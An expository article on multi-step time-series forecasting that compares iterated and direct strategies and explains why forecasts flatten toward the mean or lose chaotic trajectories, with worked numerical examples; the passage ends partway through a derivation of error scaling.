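# Multi-step time-series forecasting: iterating one-step predictions, why it fails at long range, and the alternatives

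## Forecasting several steps ahead with a one-step model

Multi-step time-series forecasting means predicting several future values of a quantity from its past values. A central bank may want to forecast the unemployment rate for each of the next twelve months, and a grid operator may want to forecast electricity demand for each of the next 48 hours. Many forecasting models predict only the next value. To forecast further ahead, a forecaster can treat the model's first prediction as if it were an observation, use it to predict the value after that, and repeat the process. *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues, 2011) describes this as the oldest and most intuitive strategy. It needs only one model, which can forecast any number of steps ahead. At long range, though, its forecasts are often poor, partly because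 the distant future of most series is hard to predict with any method and partly because the model takes its own predictions as input.

### Series, lags and noise

A time series is a sequence of observations in time order, usually at equal intervals. Here yₜ is the latest observation, yₜ₋₁ is the one before it, and yₜ₊₁ is the next value, not yet observed. The horizon h is the number of steps from the latest observation to the value being forecast, so a forecast six months ahead from monthly data has h = 6. H is the longest horizon needed.

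The past values that a model takes as inputs are its lags. An autoregression is a model that computes the next value of a series from lags of that same series. With three lags it has the form

yₜ₊₁ = f(yₜ, yₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₂) + εₜ₊₁

where f may be anything from a weighted sum to a neural network. The last term, ε, is the noise: the part of the next value that the past does not determine. Ben Taieb and Atiya, in *A Bias and Variance Analysis for Multi-Step-Ahead Time Series Forecasting*, make the usual assumptions about it, namely that each draw is independent of the others, with mean zero and the same variance σ².

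Much of the theory also assumes that the series is stationary, which means roughly that its statistical properties do not change over time. Imperial College London's *Strict Stationarity* gives a strict version, in which the joint distribution of any set of values stays the same when the whole set is shifted in time, and a weaker one for everyday use. The weaker version requires a constant mean, a constant variance, and a covariance between two values that depends only on how far apart they are in time. Prices and national income are not stationary because they trend upward. Forecasters therefore often model the changes from one period to the next and add the predicted changes to the latest level. *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods* (Marcellino, Stock and Watson, 2006) does this for many of its American economic series.

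### Why the conditional mean is the target

Even a forecaster who knew f exactly could not know the future noise, so many future values remain possible. The best single forecast depends on the error measure. The most common measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. Under MSE, the best forecast is the conditional mean, the average of the possible future values given what has been observed.

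The proof takes a few lines, and Gu (2024), in *Forecasting*, gives it in compact form. Let y be the future value, x the observations, μ the conditional mean of y given x, and g any other forecast computed from x. Write the error y − g as (y − μ) + (μ − g) and square it. This produces two squares and a cross term, 2(y − μ)(μ − g). Once x is known, μ − g is a fixed number, and y − μ averages to zero by the definition of μ, so the cross term averages to zero as well. What remains is

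E[(y − g)² | x] = E[(y − μ)² | x] + (μ − g)²

where E[· | x] means the average given x. The forecaster has no control over the first term on the right. The second is never negative, and it vanishes only when g = μ.

Suppose tomorrow's value will be either 0 or 10 with equal probability. A forecast of 5 has an expected squared error of 25, while a forecast of 0 or 10 has an expected squared error of 50. The best forecast under this measure is therefore a value that will not occur. Other measures can have different best forecasts. The median of the possible values, for instance, minimises the average absolute error.

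### The iterated procedure

At a horizon of one step, the conditional mean is simply f applied to the latest observations, since the noise averages to zero. A model trained to minimise squared one-step errors is an estimate of that function. An iterated forecast, which many authors call recursive, extends it to horizon H as follows:

1. Fit a one-step model to the observed series.
2. Fill an input window with the latest observed values, as many as the model has lags.
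3. Apply the model to the window and record the result as the forecast for the next step.
4. Add that forecast to the window as its newest value and drop the oldest value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are H forecasts.

The sequence that comes out is a rollout: the values a model produces when it runs on its own predictions.

Take a linear three-lag model in which the next value equals 2 + 0.5yₜ + 0.2yₜ₋₁ + 0.1yₜ₋₂ plus noise, and suppose that the last three observations were 12, 16 and 20. With a hat marking each forecast, the procedure runs like this:

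| Horizon | Inputs, newest first | Observed inputs | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yₜ = 20, yₜ₋₁ = 16, yₜ₋₂ = 12 | 3 | ŷₜ₊₁ = 16.40 |
| 2 | ŷₜ₊₁ = 16.40, yₜ = 20, yₜ₋₁ = 16 | 2 | ŷₜ₊₂ = 15.80 |
| 3 | ŷₜ₊₂ = 15.80, ŷₜ₊₁ = 16.40, yₜ = 20 | 1 | ŷₜ₊₃ = 15.18 |
| 4 | ŷₜ₊₃ = 15.18, ŷₜ₊₂ = 15.80, ŷₜ₊₁ = 16.40 | 0 | ŷₜ₊₄ = 14.39 |
| 5 | ŷₜ₊₄ = 14.39, ŷₜ₊₃ = 15.18, ŷₜ₊₂ = 15.80 | 0 | ŷₜ₊₅ = 13.81 |

From the fourth step on, all the model's inputs are forecasts. According to Ben Taieb and colleagues, the strategy is especially prone to inaccuracy once the horizon exceeds the number of lags, because any error in an early forecast passes into the later ones. Every forecast is still a function of the last three observed values, however. For example, substituting the first line of the table into the second turns the two-step forecast into 3 + 0.45yₜ + 0.2yₜ₋₁ + 0.05yₜ₋₂, which again gives 15.80.

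For a linear model, replacing each unknown future value with its conditional mean gives the exact conditional mean of the next value, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. Dufour (2008) calls this the chain rule for prediction. The argument fails when f is nonlinear, because the average of f over many possible inputs generally differs from f of the average input. Ben Taieb and Atiya approximate the gap at two steps as ½σ² times the second derivative of f with respect to its most recent input. Even a perfectly learned nonlinear one-step model can therefore miss the two-step conditional mean when a forecaster iterates it without noise.

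A model that fits well one step ahead may not produce a good rollout. The textbook chapter *Autoregressive Models* illustrates this with the statistician Udny Yule's autoregression for yearly sunspot numbers. In one chart, the model's one-step values, each computed from real past counts, are much closer to the record than those of an alternative model. The same chart shows a path that the model generated by itself, with random noise added at each step. This path generally resembles the record, but it includes negative values, which are impossible for sunspot counts.

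### Predicting the distant value directly

Direct forecasting fits a separate model for each horizon h to predict the value h steps ahead using only observed data, not earlier predictions. To forecast four steps ahead with three lags, the forecaster pairs each run of three consecutive historical values with the value four steps after the run's end and fits a function f₄ to those pairs. The forecast is then f₄(yₜ, yₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₂).

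In vector-output forecasting, a single model predicts all H future values at once. With three lags and H = 12, it takes in yₜ, yₜ₋₁ and yₜ₋₂ and returns twelve numbers. This approach is also called the joint strategy or MIMO (multi-input multi-output).

If the forecaster knew the process that generated the data, the choice between iterated and direct forecasting would not matter. In the linear example above, a direct two-step model with the correct coefficients would be the same as the iterated formula, 3 + 0.45yₜ + 0.2yₜ₋₁ + 0.05yₜ₋₂. Chevillon (2005), in *Direct multi-step estimation and forecasting*, makes the general point that the two methods differ in practice because forecasters must estimate the models, and the two estimation procedures give different answers.

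Both ideas were already circulating in the early 1960s. The econometrician Herman Wold described iteration in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, at a meeting that the Pontifical Academy of Sciences held in Vatican City in October 1963. He called it "forecasting by the chain principle", in which the forecast for one period is "used as an actual observation" in calculating the next.

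Marcellino and colleagues trace direct forecasting at least to a 1961 article by the statistician David Cox on exponential smoothing, a method that forecasts with a weighted average of past values, with weights that shrink by a constant factor at each step back in time. According to Chevillon, Cox compared such averages with a one-lag autoregression and showed that, if the mean of the series can shift, the parameters of the forecasting formula should depend on the horizon. He proposed mixing the two forecasts with weights that vary with the horizon.

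Lawrence Klein's *An essay on the theory of economic prediction* (1968) considers how to estimate a model meant to forecast several periods ahead. For a one-lag model with coefficient α and no constant, the iterated forecast at horizon h is αʰyₜ. Ordinary estimation chooses the α that minimises the sum of squared one-step errors. Klein instead chose the α that minimises the sum of (yₜ₊ₕ − αʰyₜ)² over the whole sample and all horizons from 1 to H. Chevillon reports that in Klein's simulations this multi-step criterion seemed to do better with small samples (50 observations as against 400). On the Wharton model, a large model of the American economy, the average error of two-step forecasts was 5.33% with the multi-step criterion and 6.29% with another estimation method.

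Klein's procedure iterates a single one-step model but fits it to predictions more than one step ahead, so it is not a direct forecast in the sense defined above. Writers have sometimes called both methods "direct", which makes the older literature confusing. Both follow the principle that a forecaster who cares about a distant horizon should fit the model with that horizon in mind.

### Three sources of error, and two complaints

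A forecast may be poor at some horizon because of the series itself, the form of the model or the amount of data. Ben Taieb and Atiya separate these causes by writing the expected squared error at each horizon as the sum of noise, squared bias and variance.

Irreducible error is the forecast error that remains even with a perfect model and unlimited data. In the three-lag example, it equals σ² at one step. At two steps it rises to 1.25σ², because the first lag has a coefficient of 0.5 and the outcome therefore contains half of the previous step's noise as well as its own. Irreducible error depends only on the process, so no forecasting strategy can reduce it.

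A model is misspecified when its form cannot express the process that generated the data. For example, a two-lag model of a three-lag process is misspecified, as is a linear model of a curved relationship. More data cannot fix this, and the forecasts are biased, meaning they are consistently offset from the conditional mean.

Estimation variance is the error that comes from fitting the parameters to a limited sample. Another stretch of the same series would have given somewhat different coefficients, and hence different forecasts. This error is larger in flexible models with many parameters. Marcellino and colleagues describe the choice between iterated and direct forecasts as a trade-off between bias and estimation variance.

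The three-part account assumes that the process stays the same and that the latest observations are accurate. Chevillon's longer list of error sources adds changes in the process and mismeasured data at the starting point. Neither is rare in economics, where governments change policy and statistical offices revise their figures.

People who iterate one-step models over long horizons tend to make one of two complaints. One is that the forecast varies for a few steps and then settles near the average of the series, while the real series keeps moving. In the three-lag example, the forecast reaches 10.43 by the twentieth step, against a long-run mean of 10. In a one-lag example in Hitchcock's *Forecasting and Time Series*, the forecast is already very near the mean at ten steps. The other complaint is that the forecast runs away or turns erratic. It may climb or fall far outside the range of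 the past data, or it may move plausibly but bear no relation to what the real series does next.

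## Why iterated forecasts flatten toward the mean

A forecast that levels off near the average of a series may be the best one available, or the model may have missed something predictable. The two cases can look identical on a chart. Telling them apart requires some idea of how quickly a correct forecast should flatten.

### Decay in the one-lag model

Let μ be the mean of a stationary series and φ a coefficient between −1 and 1. In a one-lag autoregression, each deviation from the mean equals φ times the previous deviation, plus noise:

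yₜ₊₁ − μ = φ(yₜ − μ) + εₜ₊₁

*Forecasting the AR(1) Time Series Model* derives the forecast by repeated substitution. At two steps the deviation is φ²(yₜ − μ) + φεₜ₊₁ + εₜ₊₂, and at h steps it is φʰ(yₜ − μ) plus a weighted sum of h noise terms. That noise all lies in the future and averages to zero, so the conditional mean is

ŷₜ₊ₕ = μ + φʰ(yₜ − μ)

As with any linear model, iteration gives the same answer: each pass multiplies the deviation by φ once more.

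The forecast error is the sum of the noise terms, εₜ₊ₕ + φεₜ₊ₕ₋₁ + … + φʰ⁻¹εₜ₊₁. These terms are independent, so their variances add up to σ²(1 − φ²ʰ)/(1 − φ²). The series itself has variance σ²/(1 − φ²), so the error variance is a fraction 1 − φ²ʰ of the series variance. At long horizons, the error variance approaches the full variance of the series, as Hitchcock points out, and the latest observation no longer helps.

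With φ = 0.9 and a latest value 10 units above the mean, the formulas give:

| Horizon | φʰ | Forecast, units above the mean | Error variance as a share of series variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 9.0 | 19.0% |
| 10 | 0.349 | 3.5 | 87.8% |
| 20 | 0.122 | 1.2 | 98.5% |

Predictability falls faster than the curve on the chart. The forecast's deviation from the mean takes 6.6 steps to halve, but the share of variance it explains, φ²ʰ, halves every 3.3 steps. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the general formula for this second half-life, log(1/2)/log(φ²), in *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?*

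The error of an iterated forecast grows with the horizon even when the model's coefficient is almost exact. Wang, Cai and Hong (2026), in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, simulated 4,096 series with coefficient φ = 0.9 and noise variance 1, and estimated φ as 0.9001. The MSE of the iterated forecast rose from 0.998 at one step to 4.298 at eight and 5.100 at sixteen. The sixteen-step error was also 5.100 with the true coefficient, and 5.101 when the coefficient was trained on eight-step rollouts instead of single steps. Practically all of the growth in error came from noise that arrived after the forecast date.

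### Several lags, and nonlinear models

With several lags, the forecast is a mixture of terms that each grow or shrink at their own constant rate. We can find these rates by assuming that the deviation from the mean is multiplied by the same number z at every step. For the three-lag example in the previous section, with coefficients 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, this gives z³ = 0.5z² + 0.2z + 0.1. The solutions are called the roots of the model. One is about 0.865, and the other two are a complex pair of size 0.34, whose contribution nearly vanishes within a few steps. After that, the forecast loses about 13.5% of its remaining deviation per step. At step 5 it was 3.81 above the long-run mean of 10. Fifteen more steps multiply that deviation by 0.865¹⁵, or about 0.11, so the twentieth forecast is 0.43 above the mean.

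Zhou and colleagues prove the general version for stationary autoregressions with any number of lags. The iterated forecast decays exponentially to the mean, and its error variance rises toward the series variance at an exponential rate that depends on the roots. They describe this as compounding errors and a collapse, but they also prove that iterating the correct model gives the lowest expected squared error at every horizon, so forecasts for these series should decay to the mean.

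Complex roots produce cycles. A pair of size 0.9 with a period of twelve steps makes the forecast swing above and below the mean, with each cycle 28% as high as the one before. With a root of exactly 1, called a unit root, the forecast no longer returns to the mean. According to Pollock, in *Brief Notes on Time Series*, unit roots dominate the forecast in the long run. In his example, one root is 1 and the other is between 0 and 1. The changes in the series then follow a one-lag autoregression, so the forecast adds ever smaller changes to the latest value and levels off at a value that depends on the most recent data. With two unit roots, the long-run forecast is a straight line that may slope.

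Iterated forecasts from a nonlinear model also flatten if the model is a contraction, meaning that each application shrinks the distance between any two inputs by at least a fixed proportion. The forecasts then converge from any starting value to the same fixed point, a value that the model maps to itself, but this need not be the mean of the series. Suppose that the next value is 0.5 times the absolute value of the current one, plus normal noise with variance 1. Iterating without the noise halves the forecast's magnitude at each step, so the forecast approaches 0. The series itself averages about 0.46, because a negative shock pushes the following value up just as a positive shock does. At long range, a forecast of 0 has an MSE of 1.33, compared with 1.12 for a forecast of the mean.

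Iterating a nonlinear model can miss the conditional mean after only two steps. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the next value is the square of the current one plus noise with variance 1. Starting from 0, the two-step iterated forecast is 0, while the conditional mean is 1.

### When a flat forecast is right

In *Flat forecasts* (2012), a post on his blog Hyndsight, the statistician Rob Hyndman wrote that about once a week someone told him his forecasting software had a bug because it returned the same value for every horizon. He replied that a point forecast is usually the conditional mean, which may well be the same for all future values. For independent draws around a fixed level, the best forecast at every horizon is that level. For a random walk, where each value equals the previous one plus noise, it is the last observed value. Simple exponential smoothing, the kind of weighted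 average that Cox studied, also produces a flat line.

Hyndman interprets a flat forecast as a sign that the series has no trend, no seasonal pattern and too little dependence on its past to give future values different means. Those values will still vary, but past observations don't show which will be high and which low, so a forecaster who adds peaks and troughs is guessing at their timing.

A consultant told Hyndman that he sometimes added random noise to his forecasts so that clients would stop questioning the flat lines. Hyndman objected that this increases the forecast error, and the increase is easy to calculate.

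### Why squared error favours flat forecasts

At a long enough horizon, the outcome is practically independent of everything the forecaster has observed. If the series has variance V, a flat forecast at the mean then has an expected squared error of V. A realistic path with the same mean and variance as the series, but no connection to what will happen, has an expected squared error of 2V, because the variance of the difference between two independent quantities is the sum of their variances.

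Weather forecasters express this result as root-mean-square error, the square root of the MSE. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) says the long-range error of a realistic weather simulation is 41% higher than that of a forecast that always gives the climatological average, since √2 is about 1.41. ECMWF's *Forecast Error Growth* gives the same higher level for pure guesses and for the difference between two randomly chosen states of the atmosphere.

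Running a correct model forward with a fresh draw of noise at each step produces one possible future, drawn with the right probabilities. Its expected squared error is twice that of the conditional mean at every horizon. For φ = 0.9 and h = 10, the error is 1.76V instead of 0.88V.

How much a forecast should vary depends on how well it correlates with the outcome. Let r be the correlation between forecasts and outcomes at some horizon, and let s be the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the series. If both have the same mean, the MSE is V(1 + s² − 2rs), which is smallest at s = r, where it equals V(1 − r²). Forecasts that correlate 0.35 with the outcomes should therefore vary only 0.35 times as much as the outcomes do. Scaling them up to vary as much as the outcomes raises the MSE from 0.88V to 1.30V, which is worse than forecasting the mean every time. Forecasts scaled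 this way beat the mean only when r exceeds 0.5, which with φ = 0.9 holds for the first six steps.

Comparisons by squared error can therefore favour forecasts that vary too little. ECMWF warns that a relatively inactive forecasting system can have a smaller root-mean-square error regardless of its real skill. Training a weather model on squared error can blur its maps for the same reason, and *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) examines how the choice of loss function pulls pretrained forecasters toward the mean. Alexander and Giannakis (2019) show in *Operator-Theoretic Framework for Forecasting Nonlinear Time Series with Kernel Analog Techniques* that the conditional mean is the least-squares forecast even for deterministic systems, including chaotic ones.

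Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026) prove this point in *Expectations vs. Realities*. The variance of the outcomes equals the variance of the conditional means plus the average variance of the outcomes around those means. Unless the second term is zero, the conditional means vary less than the outcomes, so no method that gives a single value for each situation can both minimise the MSE and match the distribution of the outcomes.

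Iteration does not cause this kind of flatness, and experiments by Green and colleagues suggest that iterated forecasts are often less flat than vector-output forecasts. They fitted the same types of model in both forms to nine benchmark datasets covering electricity, traffic, weather, air quality and exchange rates, with horizons of up to 200 steps. Vector-output point forecasts had the lowest MSE in 60% of the comparisons, and iterated point forecasts in 19%. But iterated forecasts came closest to the distribution of the outcomes in 39% of the comparisons, and vector-output forecasts in only 6%. Probabilistic models were best in most of the remaining comparisons. The second measure ignores timing, so a random reshuffling of the true outcomes would get a perfect score. Some of the extra variation in the iterated forecasts may therefore be useless to someone who needs to know when a peak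 will come.

### How measurement noise makes iteration flatten too fast

Iteration flattens a forecast too quickly when the inputs are noisy measurements. Suppose an instrument records a signal plus an independent measurement error at each step, and the signal follows a one-lag autoregression with coefficient φ. Let λ be the signal's share of the recorded variance.

The error in one reading is independent of later readings, so only the signal connects them. The correlation between two readings h steps apart is λφʰ. Because all readings have the same variance, this correlation is also the least-squares slope for predicting the later reading from the earlier one. At one step the slope is λφ, which underestimates φ. Zhang and Yi derive this shrinkage in *Sensitivity Analysis of Error-Contaminated Time Series Data under Autoregressive Models* (2020). They apply their methods to COVID-19 mortality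 rates in four Canadian provinces, where undetected infections and late diagnoses distorted the case counts.

The shrunken slope λφ is correct for forecasting one step ahead, because the latest reading is partly noise and should be discounted. A direct fit at horizon h also discounts that reading once, giving a slope of λφʰ. Iterating the one-step forecast applies the discount h times, giving a slope of (λφ)ʰ, even though the later inputs are forecasts with no fresh measurement error. The iterated slope is therefore too small by a factor of λʰ⁻¹.

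With φ = 0.95, λ = 0.8 and h = 10, the iterated slope is 0.76¹⁰, or about 0.064, and the direct slope is 0.8 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.479. If the latest reading is 10 units above the mean, the iterated forecast is 0.6 units above it and the direct forecast is 4.8 units above it. For a slope b, the relative MSE (the MSE as a share of the recorded variance) is 1 − 2bλφʰ + b², which is about 0.94 for the iterated forecast, 0.77 for the direct forecast and 1 for always forecasting the mean. Iteration therefore loses most of the reading's predictive value at the tenth step. The two methods are identical at one step, with a relative MSE of 0.42, so a forecaster who checks only one-step errors will not notice this loss.

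More lags reduce the fault. A single reading cannot show how much of its deviation is signal, but errors in several readings tend to cancel while the signal persists. A model with several lags averages over the readings, discounts the noise once in doing so, and can then let the estimated signal decay at nearly its true rate. Zhang and Yi give a formula for the coefficients that least squares finds with any number of lags. Applied to this example, with unlimited data, it gives the following results at ten steps:

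| Forecast | Largest root (true value 0.95) | MSE as a share of recorded variance |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated, one lag | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Iterated, two lags | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Iterated, five lags | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Direct, one lag | not applicable | 0.77 |

Adding a second lag removes most of the excess error. With five lags, the iterated forecast beats the one-lag direct forecast and comes very close to the lowest error possible with any number of past readings, about 0.745. The gain would be smaller in practice, because estimating each extra coefficient from limited data adds some variance.

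An ARMA model is a remedy that needs fewer parameters. It uses past one-step forecast errors as well as past values, so it works like an autoregression with many lags. *Estimation in autoregressive model with measurement error* (2011) compares this approach with other estimators and notes that it works only when the underlying relationship is linear.

The choice between iterated and direct forecasts also depends on the relative size of measurement noise and process noise, which enters the signal itself and affects its later values. In *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, Green, Day and colleagues (2025) simulated two-lag processes with different amounts of each, and found that direct forecasts tended to do better when measurement noise dominated and iterated forecasts when process noise did.

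Too few lags can flatten a forecast even when the readings are almost exact. Wang and colleagues simulated a point that moves around a circle by 0.4 radians per step, and gave the model only its horizontal position, with a little noise. A single position does not show which way the point is moving. The best linear one-lag forecast multiplies the latest position by about 0.92, the cosine of 0.4, so iterating it moves the forecast toward the centre but never past it. After eight steps, the real point is roughly on the opposite side of the circle. Wang and colleagues also trained small neural networks using only one-step errors. At sixteen steps, the MSE was 0.778 with just the latest position as input and 0.056 with the latest eight.

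Incomplete observation can also make a forecast flatten too late, which can be just as wrong as flattening too early. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of two linked variables in which the forecaster sees only one, through a noisy sensor. Both roots of the true system are 0.9, but the one-lag fit has a slope of 0.99, so its iterated forecast hardly decays over the first dozen steps.

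### Checking a flat forecast

The most informative check is to compare the iterated forecast with a direct fit at the same horizon, using the same lags. For a one-lag model, this means comparing the fitted one-step slope raised to the power h with the correlation between observed values h steps apart. In the measurement-noise example, these are 0.064 and 0.479. For larger models, the forecaster can compare the two forecasts' errors on data that neither model has seen. The forecaster can also regress past outcomes on their iterated forecasts. The slope should be near 1, and a slope well above 1 means the forecasts are too flat. In the example, it would be about 7.5.

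Small differences between the iterated and direct forecasts are weak evidence of a fault in the one-step model. Somalwar and colleagues show that when the one-step model is correct, the iterated forecast has the lower error in large samples, because the direct method has to estimate more parameters. A fault is more likely if the direct forecast is clearly more accurate at several neighbouring horizons. Agreement between the two forecasts doesn't rule out a fault, since both use the same lags and miss anything outside them.

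A model with a short input window can miss seasonal patterns. If electricity demand is usually higher at six in the evening than at three in the morning, that difference is predictable weeks ahead, and a correct hourly forecast will keep repeating it. The forecaster can compare the flat forecast with the historical average for each hour, weekday or month. If those averages predict new data better, the model needs calendar inputs or a lag as long as the season. A forecast whose daily or yearly cycle shrinks with each repetition is also suspect, because a stable seasonal pattern does not fade at longer horizons.

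The remaining check is to refit the one-step model with more lags, iterate it again and see whether the long-range forecast changes. The forecaster should choose the number of lags by the error at the horizon that matters, because one-step error can understate the benefit of adding lags. In the measurement-noise example, going from one lag to five lowers the one-step MSE only from 0.42 to 0.36, but lowers the ten-step MSE from 0.94 to 0.75. If longer windows, direct fits and seasonal averages all predict new data no better than the flat line, the series' past values probably contain no more useful information for predicting that far ahead, and any improvement would have to come from other data, such as a weather forecast for the grid operator.

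## Why iterated forecasts of chaotic systems lose the trajectory

Chaotic systems are unpredictable at long range even when they contain no noise. An iterated forecast of such a system may keep rising and falling with the right size and rhythm indefinitely, but its peaks eventually stop coinciding with the real ones. How soon this happens depends mainly on how fast the system amplifies small errors and how large the first error is.

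### Chaos and the Lyapunov exponent

The state of a system is the set of values that determines what it does next, such as the angle and speed of a swinging pendulum. In a chaotic system, the states stay within a bounded range but never settle into a fixed point or a repeating cycle. The set of states the system keeps visiting is its attractor. Almost any two nearby states move apart exponentially, until they are about as far apart as two states picked at random. *Chaotic time series Part II* (Lillekjendlie, Kugiumtzis and Christophersen, 1994) describes such a system as globally constrained but "locally unstable everywhere".

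The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast nearby states separate. (It has nothing to do with the λ of the previous section.) If two states start a small distance δ₀ apart, their distance after h steps is on average about

δₕ ≈ δ₀e^(λh)

and λ is positive in a chaotic system. When the state is a single number and xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ), each step multiplies a small error by the slope of f at the current value, so λ is the average of ln|f′(xₜ)| along the trajectory. With several variables, errors grow in some directions and shrink in others, and the largest exponent governs the forecast. Forecasters can also estimate exponents from data without knowing f. The method in *Lyapunov exponents* tracks the growth of small volumes on the attractor, with applications to a chemical reaction and to fluid flow.

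Often only one variable is observable, but lags of that variable can stand in for the missing ones. Floris Takens proved that 2d + 1 lags are enough for almost all systems with an attractor of dimension d. However, the thesis *Prediction in Projection* (2018) argues that models often forecast better with fewer lags than a perfect reconstruction needs.

### How long a forecast can last

Suppose the forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ. Setting δ₀e^(λh) equal to Δ and solving for h gives the predictability time:

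h = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

The length of a useful forecast grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's accuracy. A measurement ten times as accurate adds only 2.3/λ steps, whether the forecast previously lasted ten steps or a thousand. Here λ is the Lyapunov exponent, and 1/λ is the Lyapunov time, in which errors grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

The logistic map, xₜ₊₁ = r xₜ(1 − xₜ), is the standard small example. At r = 4 it produces a chaotic series between 0 and 1. If x = sin²(πθ), where θ is an angle measured in fractions of a turn, then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²(πθ)cos²(πθ) = sin²(2πθ). Each step therefore doubles the angle and any error in it, so the Lyapunov exponent λ is ln 2, or about 0.69. An initial error of one millionth should reach order one after ln(1,000,000)/ln 2 ≈ 19.9 steps.

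Two series that start at 0.300000 and 0.300001 follow this closely:

| Step | First series | Second series | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.08795 | 0.08793 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.04342 | 0.04297 | 0.00045 |
| 15 | 0.17695 | 0.15051 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

The two trajectories would look the same on a chart for the first ten steps, but by the twentieth, one would be near the top of the range and the other near the bottom.

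A one-step model that makes a new error of ε at every step does only slightly worse than one that starts with an error of ε and makes no more. In the logistic map, the errors add up to at most about ε(1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ʰ⁻¹) = ε(2ʰ − 1) after h steps, which is almost the same as a single error of ε doubled h times. The formula for the predictability time therefore also gives a fair estimate for an imperfect model, with its one-step error in place of δ₀, as long as the model's path stays close to the real attractor.

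The exponent is an average, and the rate of error growth in individual forecasts varies around it. In the table, the error grows by a factor of about 20 in the first five steps and 58 between steps 10 and 15, although five doublings would give 32. Kennel and five co-authors argue that local exponents, which measure growth from a particular state over a limited time, are more relevant to predictability than the global one. Local exponents vary widely over an attractor, and errors stop growing once they are as large as the attractor itself. Both effects can hide the exponential growth, so a system may be chaotic even if its forecast errors don't appear to grow exponentially.

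For systems that combine fast small-scale motion with slow large-scale motion, the formula may be too optimistic. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) considers systems, with the atmosphere as the motivating case, in which small errors grow at a faster rate than large ones. If the growth rate of an error of size E is aE^(−β), for positive constants a and β, the error after time t is

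E(t) = (E₀^β + aβt)^(1/β)

The time the error takes to reach Δ is then (Δ^β − E₀^β)/(aβ). As the initial error E₀ shrinks to zero, this time approaches Δ^β/(aβ), which is finite, so even a perfectly precise measurement can't extend the forecast past that limit. Each halving of the initial error adds less time than the one before.

### The same limit for direct forecasts

Forecasting a distant step directly, without the intermediate steps, doesn't extend the predictability time. A direct forecast uses the same measured values as an iterated one. If two states with the same measured values lead to different outcomes, no function of those values can predict both. In the logistic map, starting values within one millionth of 0.3 lead to outcomes at step 20 that cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. A few steps later, the best forecast by squared error is the average of the outcomes, which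 is close to 0.5, the mean of the series.

Direct and iterated forecasts settle at different levels of error once they reach the limit. Berry and Das (2022), in *Learning theory for dynamical systems*, compared them on Edward Lorenz's 1963 system of three equations. The root-mean-square error of the iterated forecasts settled at about √2 times the size of the signal, and that of the direct forecasts at about the size of the signal itself. These levels match those derived in the previous section for a realistic but unrelated path and for a flat line at the mean, respectively. Berry and Das found the same pattern with two kinds of model, and they prove results about the long-range errors that agree with it. The direct error depends on how quickly the system's correlations decay, while the iterated error depends on the exponents and on how well the chosen type of model can represent the one-step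 map.

Beyond the predictability time, direct forecasts have lower squared error than iterated ones only because they predict roughly the long-run mean. Comparing the two is more useful at shorter horizons, where the trajectory is still partly predictable.

### Why iteration can win before the limit

At r = 4, the function that takes x to its value h steps later is sin²(2ʰ arcsin √x). Its graph has 2ʰ⁻¹ humps, each rising from 0 to 1 and falling back. There is one hump at one step, 32 at six steps and 512 at ten. A direct model has to learn all of them from data. The observations are spread evenly across the humps, so 1,000 training pairs give a ten-step model about two per hump. That is too few to locate the humps, and training on squared error then pushes the model's forecasts toward 0.5.

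A one-step model needs to learn only the single parabola, and Lillekjendlie and colleagues show that 20 pairs are enough to reveal its shape. Iterating the model produces the other humps, because each pass folds the range again. In *Nonlinear Signal Processing Using Neural Networks*, Lapedes and Farber (1987) trained a network with five hidden units on 1,000 pairs from this map. Its one-step error on 500 new points was 0.00014 times the standard deviation of the series. That error would have to double about 13 times to equal the standard deviation, so iterating this network should give useful forecasts for around a dozen steps.

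The advantage depends on having a nonlinear model. Successive values of this series are uncorrelated, so a linear one-lag model has a slope of zero and forecasts the mean even one step ahead. A linear direct model also forecasts the mean at every horizon. The previous section's check, which compares iterated and direct linear fits, would therefore show perfect agreement, even though both forecasts are flat and the right model can predict the series almost exactly.

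### How the errors scale with the amount of data

*Predicting chaotic time series* (Farmer and Sidorowich, 1987) proposed a general method for forecasting chaotic data. The method represents the state by lagged values and learns the map from one state to the next by local approximation, fitting a simple function only to the recorded states nearest the current one. Farmer and Sidorowich derived an error estimate and tested the method on simulated data and on measurements from two fluid experiments. Lillekjendlie and colleagues credit them and Casdagli (*Nonlinear prediction of chaotic time series*, 1989) with the argument that iterated forecasts outperform direct ones. *Tools for Analyzing Observed Chaotic Data* (Abarbanel, 1995) gives the scaling behind this argument.

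Suppose the forecaster has N recorded states spread over an attractor of dimension d. The typical distance w between neighbouring states is then proportional to N^(−1/d). The forecaster fits a polynomial of degree M around the current state. With M = 0 the forecast copies what followed the nearest recorded state, and with M = 1 it uses a local linear fit. By Taylor's theorem, the fit's error is roughly wᴹ⁺¹ times the true function's (M + 1)th derivative.

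For the one-step map this derivative is moderate, so the error starts at about wᴹ⁺¹ and iteration multiplies it by e^(λh). The h-step map is much more crumpled. It varies over distances e^(λh) times shorter, which makes its (M + 1)th derivative larger by that factor raised to the power M + 1. Leaving out constants, the two errors are:

- iterated: wᴹ⁺¹ × e^(λh)
- direct: (w × e^(λh))ᴹ⁺¹

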